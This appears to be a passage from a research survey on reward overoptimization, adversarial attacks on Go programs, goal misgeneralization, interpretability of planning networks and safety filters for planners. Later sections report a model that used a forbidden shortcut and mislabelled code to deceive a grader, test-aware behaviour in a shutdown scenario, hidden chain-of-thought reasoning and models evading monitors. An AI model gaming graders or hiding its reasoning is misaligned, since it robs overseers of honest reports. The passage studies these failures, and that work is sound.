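Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so long after extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy, as in the mildest version of the optimizer's curse, would not explain the fall, because gold reward would then keep rising along with proxy reward. Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the problem, and proxies trained on fewer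 than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

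### When more search stops helping

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term *hacking threshold* for the point at which further search starts to reduce true reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, true reward changes direction at most once as search gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe hacking as inevitable, although their theorem allows for search that never does harm. Because there is at most one turning point, developers can look for the best value of n if they have some answers with both proxy and true scores.

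Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n sampling is vulnerable to reward hacking when n is large. They also give a more cautious algorithm whose performance doesn't get worse as n grows. So reward hacking depends on how the search uses its samples as well as how many it takes.

How much search is safe also depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain cannot exceed

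σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. If σ is 1 and p is 1%, 600 comparisons can support a gain of at most 2.3 and 300,000 can support at most 4.2. Collecting 500 times as much data doesn't even double the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit, but it can still lead to overrated answers.

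In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, both for best-of-n sampling and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. They imitated training by giving more weight to high-scoring answers within a fixed set of 8,192 per prompt, without actually training a policy. Best-of-n sampling chose from the same set, so the agreement between the two methods provides little evidence about training that leads a model to answers it would never have written before.

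A search can also fail by discarding good options. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a search that builds solutions one step at a time. A language model proposes several next steps, a *verifier* (a network trained to judge partial solutions) scores them, and the search continues only from those with the highest scores. They compared this with *repeated sampling*, which writes many complete solutions independently. For both methods, they counted a problem as solved if any of the final solutions was correct.

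The table shows the advantage of search, in percentage points, for one 7-billion-parameter model on a standard set of competition problems. The verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer.

| Difficulty | Search's advantage with 1 final solution | With 32 final solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |

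In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and problem set, the verifier had at some step rejected every path that could still have led to the right answer. Repeated sampling avoids this because no verifier discards paths along the way. But someone still has to recognise the correct solution among the 32 samples, and the comparison leaves that step out. Current models solve such problems far more reliably, so the experiment's explanation of why search fails is more useful than its exact figures.

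### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spots

In Go, the rules are known exactly and the objective is to win, so a program's world model and stated objective can both be perfect. KataGo, a leading open-source program, still relies on learned policy and value networks to guide its tree search, as AlphaZero does.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a fixed copy and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and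 the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The next weakness was harder to fix. A new attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't indicate a loss until one move before the capture. The attacker played poorly in general and lost to human amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

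The table shows how often this attacker won against the original KataGo, which didn't have the passing rule. A *visit* is one pass of the tree search, so more visits mean more search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, and a search of 10 million visits can take more than an hour. Search made the program harder to exploit but did not make it safe. One likely reason it helped is that looking ahead with the exact rules can reveal a coming capture that the value network's estimate misses. A planner that relies on a learned reward model for its final evaluation can't correct errors in that model by looking further ahead.

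The table shows only how search affects one set of networks. It does not compare a planner with a model-free policy, because even without search, KataGo plays from a policy network that learned to imitate its own tree search. The attacker, which optimised against KataGo's mistakes, also used search. In Turner and Baker's account of grader optimization, an agent's own search plays the attacker's role by optimising against the grader's mistakes.

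People can carry out the attack too. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the existing attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further and it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each one:

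| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Games a new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training the program and attacker in turn | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds, the defended program reliably beat the attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker separately, with less than 5% of the computing power the defended program had used. This attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. More search largely stopped this attacker, but not the final attacker from the nine rounds.

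All the attacks in the table still used some form of ring. The defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea, which a person can explain to a beginner. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains mainly against itself and may never encounter such strategies.

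### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives a planner and a model-free policy the same flawed reward in the same environment and measures how well each does by the true reward. Gao and colleagues came close, but their search method, best-of-n sampling, only chooses among finished answers. It doesn't predict the results of a sequence of actions or replan after each action.

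In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested real planners with learned rewards on simulated robots. They trained the reward models on comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. At each step, a planner made 256 random variations of the plan suggested by a policy, scored them, and carried out the first action of their weighted average. This average gave substantial weight to many plans in *gentle search* and nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring plans in *hard search*. The planner used the exact simulator in the main tests, so errors in a world model could not explain the results.

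The comparison policy learned by imitating recorded behaviour and never trained on the reward. The table gives each agent's true return:

| Task and source of comparisons | Imitating policy | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running on two legs, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping on one leg, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
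| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated judgements | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human judgements | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated judgements | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search with the learned reward did worse than the imitating policy in every row of the table. Except in the hopping task, the search did much better with the true reward, so most of the damage came from errors in the learned one. In a window-opening task outside the table, however, hard search with a learned reward raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

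The human judgements about the drawer produced the worst result. With them, hard search failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, while the imitating policy opened it in all 10. When the person expressed a preference, it agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted held-out judgements with 97% accuracy. But the person couldn't choose between the movements in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true return, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. The planner needed to distinguish between nearly equal movements, and the reward model had learned too little about those. In one recorded run, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it.

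Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore predicted the planner's performance poorly. A reward model for the drawer task, trained on 500 simulated judgements, had 88% accuracy, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the proposals' true returns.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a given amount of error can cost in the worst case. Suppose the planner spreads its weight equally over the k highest-scoring of N plans, and the errors in the plans' scores have standard deviation σ. The true average gain over choosing at random can fall short of the predicted gain by as much as

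σ√(N/k − 1)

Suppose the scores of 256 plans are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.5. The best plan scores about 2.8 above average, but the possible shortfall is 0.5 × √255 = 8.0, so the planner has no guarantee of doing better than chance. Softer selection from the top 64 plans lowers the average predicted gain to 1.3, but it also lowers the possible shortfall to 0.9, which leaves a guaranteed gain of about 0.4.

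Collecting judgements about the planner's own movements helped more than any other remedy tried. In the drawer task, replacing half of the 500 simulated judgements with ones about these movements raised the return from hard search from 504 to 834. The return rose to 975, above that of the imitating policy, when the planner also averaged five reward models and subtracted a penalty where they disagreed.

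A policy trained by reinforcement learning on the 300 human judgements might also have learned to pull at the air in front of the drawer. Bakshi and Bose didn't train one, so their results show that search can severely exploit a learned reward, but they don't show that training would have exploited it less.

A direct test would also need a fair way to judge the results. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared best-of-16 sampling with reinforcement learning for a text-to-image model. Training used an object detector as the reward, while search chose images with a vision-language model, so the two methods did not share a flawed reward. People found the correct content less often in the images chosen by search, by 5.5 percentage points in the first of two checks. On the same images, the measured gap shifted in favour of whichever method had optimised for something similar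 to the automatic judge. It was about twice as large with a judge similar to the training reward, and there was no gap with one similar to the search's scorer.

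## Can the goal of an end-to-end policy be found and changed?

If researchers could find and edit a goal inside a policy's network, developers could control the policy in much the same way as a planner, and the planner's readable objective would no longer be an advantage. So far, the most detailed work has been on small networks that play puzzle games.

### A plan inside a policy

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a model-free agent that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries numbers over from one calculation to the next, and it runs its calculation three times before each move. Agents of this design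 outperform MuZero at Sokoban and play better with extra computing time. That looks like planning, but a large set of habits might produce the same behaviour.

Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers encode the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each value is up, down, left, right or never.

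They tested the guess with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, the probe gives each possible answer k a score

l_k = w_k · g

by multiplying every number in g by a weight and adding the results. It then picks the answer with the highest score. A probe with five answers has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to work out a Sokoban plan by itself. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board, which means the network had already done most of the work.

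Together, the answers for all 64 squares form a map of arrows. The arrows usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing step. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet, whereas MuZero only searches forward. Sometimes the agent began with a short route that could not work and replaced it with a longer one. When the agent was forced to stand still for five moves, giving it 15 extra rounds of calculation, the plan predicted its later actions steadily better.

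A readable plan might still have no effect on behaviour, so Bush and colleagues tried to change it. The weights used to read an answer can also be used to change it, because adding w_k to a square's numbers raises the score for answer k. Suppose a network kept only two numbers per square, with weights of (1, 0) for "up" and (0, 1) for "never". A square holding (0.2, 0.9) would read as "never". Adding (1, 0) would change it to (1.2, 0.9), which reads as "up".

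The researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 where it could push the last box along a short or long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

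| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, perhaps because any disturbance on the short path can make the agent avoid it. But their results varied widely, and the probe weights did better in every layer. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. It is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan like this.

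### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design in more detail in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a plan in the network that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent often paces in circles at the start of a level. Training encourages the pacing, which gives the network more time to compute before the agent pushes a box.

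Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of the calculation itself. The network stores 96 *channels*, grids with one number for each square. They call 59 of these path channels. In a typical one, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

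1. It marks a first move next to each box, each target and the agent.
2. It extends these routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prefers to go straight unless something is in the way.
3. Where a route meets an obstacle, it enters negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase the last few steps.
4. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

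The weights that extend a route encode how each move changes a position, so they amount to part of a world model that nobody built into the agent. Richens and colleagues showed how to recover such knowledge from an agent's choices, but here the researchers read it from the weights.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers could not say what 21 of the 96 channels do, so their account is incomplete, but it was still useful. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and they got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as large.

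### A plan is not a goal

These edits changed the agent's route or how far it could plan, but did not give it a new goal. After Bush and colleagues' interventions, the agent still pushed the boxes onto the targets.

A plan shows where an agent is heading but may not show why. Suppose a probe reveals that the delivery robot is about to go east three times, which will take it to the office. The robot may have learned to deliver parcels, to enter the office with or without a parcel, or to go as far east as it can. All three goals produce the same plan in this building and would have earned the full reward in training. They would produce different plans only if somebody changed the building or the job.

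CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, which matched the goal they intended. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards competently, but it missed the coin and went to the end of the level.

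This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. An agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that nobody intended. It differs from reward hacking because the reward contained no error. Training had never distinguished getting the coin from moving right. Hubinger and colleagues described the same problem with their maze of red doors, but that was a thought experiment.

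More varied training helps. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent pursue coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another method, in which the agent continues learning on levels where the coin has moved but receives no reward there. To vary training usefully, developers need to know which two things their training has failed to separate. That was easy in CoinRun because the researchers had set up the confusion themselves, but it would be much harder for a household robot or a general assistant.

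### Moving the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the goal inside one of these networks. Alex Turner, the critic of grader optimization, supervised the project. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right area of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

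Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a junction. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the junction, predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals and to pursue one or the other depending partly on how close the cheese looks. This resembles Turner's picture of values as influences that are active only in some situations.

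About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these channels, high numbers followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. To see whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues copied their contents from one maze into another. This changed the network's preferred move at the junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the location of the cheese, but also some other information.

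The researchers then tried to choose the destination themselves. They raised a single number in one channel, at the position where they wanted the network to go. It often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability of each correct move on the way to a square and calculated the geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The average of this probability over every square the network could reach, in 13 by 13 mazes with no real cheese, was 0.647 when they edited one number and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the 11 channels. These figures apply to each step, so the chance of following a whole path is much lower. At 0.695 per step, the network has only a 2.6% chance of making all ten moves of a ten-step path correctly, although it may still arrive later if it takes a wrong turn.

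The edits worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner and became less effective in larger mazes. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also detect cheese in ways that the researchers had not found. Another experiment suggests that the strength of the network's goals cannot simply be turned up or down. The researchers calculated a vector for how the network's activity changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner strengthened the corner's pull, but subtracting it did not weaken that pull.

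Mini and colleagues partly found and changed the goal of a maze-solving policy without retraining it, but the corner the agent had learned to seek still affected where an edit could send it. A planner that is given a picture of its goal can be changed more cleanly, because it keeps no trace of the previous goal.

### Could a planner learn the wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralization could also affect planners that learn their objectives. MuZero learns its reward and value functions from experience, so if the coin were always next to the right-hand wall, both functions might respond to the wall instead of the coin. MuZero did well on new levels of the Procgen games, which include CoinRun. But the coin is always at the right end of CoinRun's standard levels, so those scores can't show which goal MuZero learned.

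Developers could avoid part of the problem by writing the reward function themselves, so that it gives 1 for touching a coin and 0 otherwise. But a learned value function could still mislead the planner. Suppose the character is seven moves from the right end of the level, and the coin is five moves behind it. The planner looks three moves ahead with a discount rate of 0.9. Its value function was learned on levels where the coin was at the end, so it assigns a value of 0.9ᵈ⁻¹ to a position d moves from the end.

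- If the character goes forward three moves, it will be four moves from the end, so the plan scores 0.9³ × 0.9³ = 0.53.
- If it goes back three moves, it will be ten moves from the end, so the plan scores 0.9³ × 0.9⁹ = 0.28.

The planner goes forward and misses the coin, even though its reward function is correct. If the coin were within three moves, the plan to get it would score at least 0.81 and the planner would choose it. A misgeneralized value function therefore does the most harm when a goal is beyond the search horizon, as happened when developers replaced only the guard robot's reward function.

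The planner makes the mistake easier to diagnose. Developers can give its value function a state with the coin in the middle of a level and see whether the estimate rises near the coin or near the wall. Many model-free agents, including the Sokoban network, also learn to estimate value. But they don't use the estimate to choose moves, so a correct estimate would not prove that the policy pursues the right goal.

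### Looking for aims in larger models

Language models are far larger than these game-playing networks, but researchers can read some of their internal activity too. In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool that puts the internal states of its model Claude into words. Infobae's *Una IA que aprendió a hacer trampa* (2026) describes a test in which an early version of the model received a programming task and a rule against a particular shortcut. The model used the shortcut anyway and added a false label to the code to hide this from the grading system. The tool revealed explicit reasoning about how to deceive the grader that did not appear in the visible answer.

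In another test, the model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and came across compromising information about him. It did not blackmail him, and it gave ethical arguments in its visible reasoning. But the tool detected the thought that the situation looked like a scenario built to manipulate the model. As in CoinRun, this behaviour is ambiguous. The model may be averse to blackmail, or it may behave well when it suspects a test. In programming tests, the tool detected such suspicions 26% of the time, while the model mentioned them less than 1% of the time.

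A description of a model's internal state is evidence about its aims, but the description could be wrong, or the state might have little influence on the model's behaviour. Researchers can check this by changing the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. The edits to the Sokoban and maze networks provided that kind of evidence.

### Reading what a model writes

When a language model reasons in text before it acts, developers have the simpler option of reading that text, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. If the text records what caused the model to act as it did, then a policy trained end to end has something close to a readable objective.

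A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers put hints into test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned to exploit a flawed reward disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

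Some researchers think that tests of this kind make chains of thought look less reliable than they are. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, whose work appears in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the test because they didn't mention the hint were classified as faithful by other measures. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their safety team at Google DeepMind has helped move the field away from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

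Whether a model can disguise its reasoning also matters. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, researchers asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Across 13 models, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. These low rates were reassuring in early 2026, but newer models have more control over their reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on monitoring this reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

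Monitors sometimes miss more violations when they can read an agent's reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in records of another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, Exame reports. It may have accepted plausible justifications for actions it should have questioned. But OpenAI has not explained the result or said how many records the comparison covered. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

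### When training changes the reasoning

Further training can make a model's reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for planning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to hide the shortcuts instead of giving them up.

A simple example shows how such a penalty can backfire. Suppose a model earns 1 for code that passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time. A shortcut that the model works out in its written reasoning always passes, and a shortcut that it takes without mentioning it passes 80% of the time. At first, the written shortcut earns the most. If developers subtract 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the written shortcut's average reward falls to 0.5, below the 0.6 for an honest attempt. But the unmentioned shortcut still earns 0.8, so training now favours it. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would think the model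 had stopped taking shortcuts.

In its safety report for the model Gemini 4 Argon, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He writes that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat a monitor when it has an incentive to, but becomes worse at hard tasks when it does so.

Developers sometimes fail to keep a model's reasoning out of the reward function's input. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

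A penalty on the final answer alone can have a similar effect. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained a small language model on text puzzles and, in one version, penalised it for each use of a certain word in its answer. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, and each word depends on the words before it. If the reasoning avoids the penalised word, the answer is more likely to avoid it too, so training can reinforce that reasoning even though the penalty applies only to the answer.

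A planner chooses its plan using the scores it logs, so the log records the actual basis of the choice, even though the scores may come from a learned network that is hard to interpret. In a language model, however, the written reasons can change while the behaviour stays the same, so developers need to check after each round of training whether the reasoning still predicts the behaviour.

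## Can a planner be restrained without losing control of its goal?

A planner's log records a mistake only after it happens. To prevent mistakes, developers can restrain the planner's search. The round-trip check does this without changing the objective. Other restraints add learned components that also influence where the agent goes, so they can make the planner safer but its goal harder to change.

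### Penalties for uncertainty

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn the same task from different starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where training data was plentiful and to differ elsewhere. PETS, a method from 2018, planned with an ensemble and averaged each plan's score over the networks' predictions. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, credit such ensembles with letting agents learn control from less experience. MOPO, from 2020, trained a policy inside a learned model and subtracted a penalty from each predicted reward:

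r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

A planner can also penalize plans for which its world models predict different returns. Suppose the delivery robot has five world models and two possible plans. All five predict a return of 0.7 for a familiar corridor. For a ramp the robot has never used, four predict 1 and one predicts 0, which gives an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the planner subtracts the standard deviation, the ramp scores 0.4 and the robot takes the corridor. But if the recordings contain no locked doors, all five models may predict that a locked door will open, and the penalty will be zero.

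*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows why checking whether a predicted state looks safe isn't enough. In one experiment, the world model's training data contained no examples of a simulated car entering a forbidden zone. When the model predicted a path into the zone, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. The paper's method therefore measures how much an ensemble's predictions differ for each action and treats large differences as a hazard. In a test where every dangerous state was missing from the training data, this method identified 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a method that judged only how unusual the state looked.

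They then had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block from a stack of three. A filter replaced any action it classified as unsafe.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known dangers only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known dangers and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known dangers and all uncertainty, including ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

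The arm's actions came from a Dreamer policy, so this remedy works for policies as well as planners. It leaves a planner's objective readable and replaceable, but behaviour may follow a new objective less closely. If the new destination is in a part of the building with few recordings, the penalty will discourage the robot from going there. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that could reduce this problem by comparing each predicted state with what the robot then observes and adjusting the filter's caution to the size of the error. Seo and colleagues also warn that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations.

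### Training the world model on its planner's plans

Developers can also try to correct the errors that a planner exploits. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, tested two ways of doing this with DINO-WM and a gradient-based planner.

In *online world modeling*, the planner plans a route between the start and end of a recorded path. A simulator carries out the plan, and the world model trains on the simulated outcome. In *adversarial world modeling*, the researchers find the small change to each recorded state or action that most increases the model's prediction error, then train the model to predict the recorded outcome despite the change. The table shows how often each version reached the goal.

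| Task | Original model | Trained on planner's plans | Adversarial training | Original model, cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own plans helped only on PointMaze, and it did not reduce the gap between the predicted and actual distance from the goal. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data isn't enough. Small changes to an action made the predicted cost rise and fall erratically, which makes it hard for a gradient-based planner to find good plans. Adversarial training smoothed the predicted cost, while training on the planner's own plans barely changed it. With adversarial training, the planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method on these tasks in about a tenth of the time.

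Neither method puts a goal into the world model. Users still supply a goal picture when the planner runs, so developers can find, set and change the objective as before. Unlike adversarial training, training on the planner's plans uses goals, so its corrections may not extend to goals that differ from those used in training. It also needs a simulator.

### Guardrails on predicted states

LeCun's guardrail costs apply to states that the world model predicts. In the example of oil on the kitchen floor, a penalty of 10 kept the delivery robot in the hall. If the world model wrongly predicts a dry floor, the guardrail cost is zero and the robot drives across the oil, even if the penalty is raised to 1,000.

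Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, tested a guardrail of this kind in simulated parking. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's clearance from obstacles and added a large penalty to any plan whose predicted clearance fell below zero. Despite the penalty, many attempts ended in a collision, a departure from the permitted area or, for the tractor-trailer, jackknifing. Their alternative, JEPA-Shield, did much better:

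| Task | Penalty: success | Penalty: unsafe | JEPA-Shield: success | JEPA-Shield: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor-trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car, photorealistic scene | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

JEPA-Shield checks each plan as follows:

1. Convert the predicted latent states into positions and angles.
2. Add a margin for error around each one.
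3. Check every placement of the vehicle within the margin against a map of obstacles.
4. Keep only as much of the plan as would still let the vehicle stop safely afterwards.

Kim and colleagues set the margin using a technique called *conformal prediction*. They put different kinds of prediction error on a common scale and found the model's largest error in each of 1,000 recorded drives it had not trained on. The margin is the 951st smallest of these 1,000 errors. On a new drive of the same kind, all errors will fall within the margin with a probability of at least 95%. When the margin was removed, success on the tractor-trailer task fell to 72.9% and some attempts were unsafe again, compared with 34.4% unsafe attempts without the shield.

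The guarantee holds only if the vehicle starts with a valid plan for stopping, obstacles stay still, and the map shows all of them. It covers only the end of each 0.2-second block of actions, and only if the vehicle carries out the plan without replanning. Most importantly, the selected plan must resemble the recorded drives. A planner searches for unusually good scores, so its chosen plan may have larger errors than a typical drive. The 288 attempts without an accident are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true accident rate of about 1%.

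JEPA-Shield improves control in one respect: developers can state its limits in metres and degrees and change them without retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) offers similar flexibility when nobody can write the limit as a formula. The user supplies a picture of what the robot should avoid, and the filter keeps the robot away from states whose latent representations are similar to the picture's. This has the same problem as goal pictures, because a learned encoder determines which states count as similar.

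An encoder can also make a filter too cautious. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter can distinguish only what the encoder preserves. If a dry floor and an oily floor produce the same latent state, the filter has to block both or allow both. For language-model agents that use predictions as guardrails, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more on a world model did not steadily improve safety, could reduce task completion and required much more computation.

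A policy trained on demonstrations was also dangerous in the parking tests. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter robot policy from NVIDIA. It parked the car every time when they replayed its training episodes, but in new scenarios it succeeded 15.6% of the time, and 77.1% of its attempts were unsafe.

### Searching among familiar actions

Planners also make fewer mistakes if they consider only the kinds of action that the world model was trained on. MuZero's policy prior steers the search toward such actions, and CriticJEPA uses a network that proposes whole plans. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the set of actions that the planner searches.

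The cross-entropy method usually starts with random actions. Random commands make a four-legged robot with eight motors twitch instead of walk, and the recordings a world model learns from contain little twitching. Skill-JEPA compresses every four recorded actions into a short code called a *skill*. Training makes the skills follow a standard bell curve, and the planner draws its first samples from that same curve. A decoder turns each sample into actions that suit the robot's current position, so a random skill usually produces a plausible movement.

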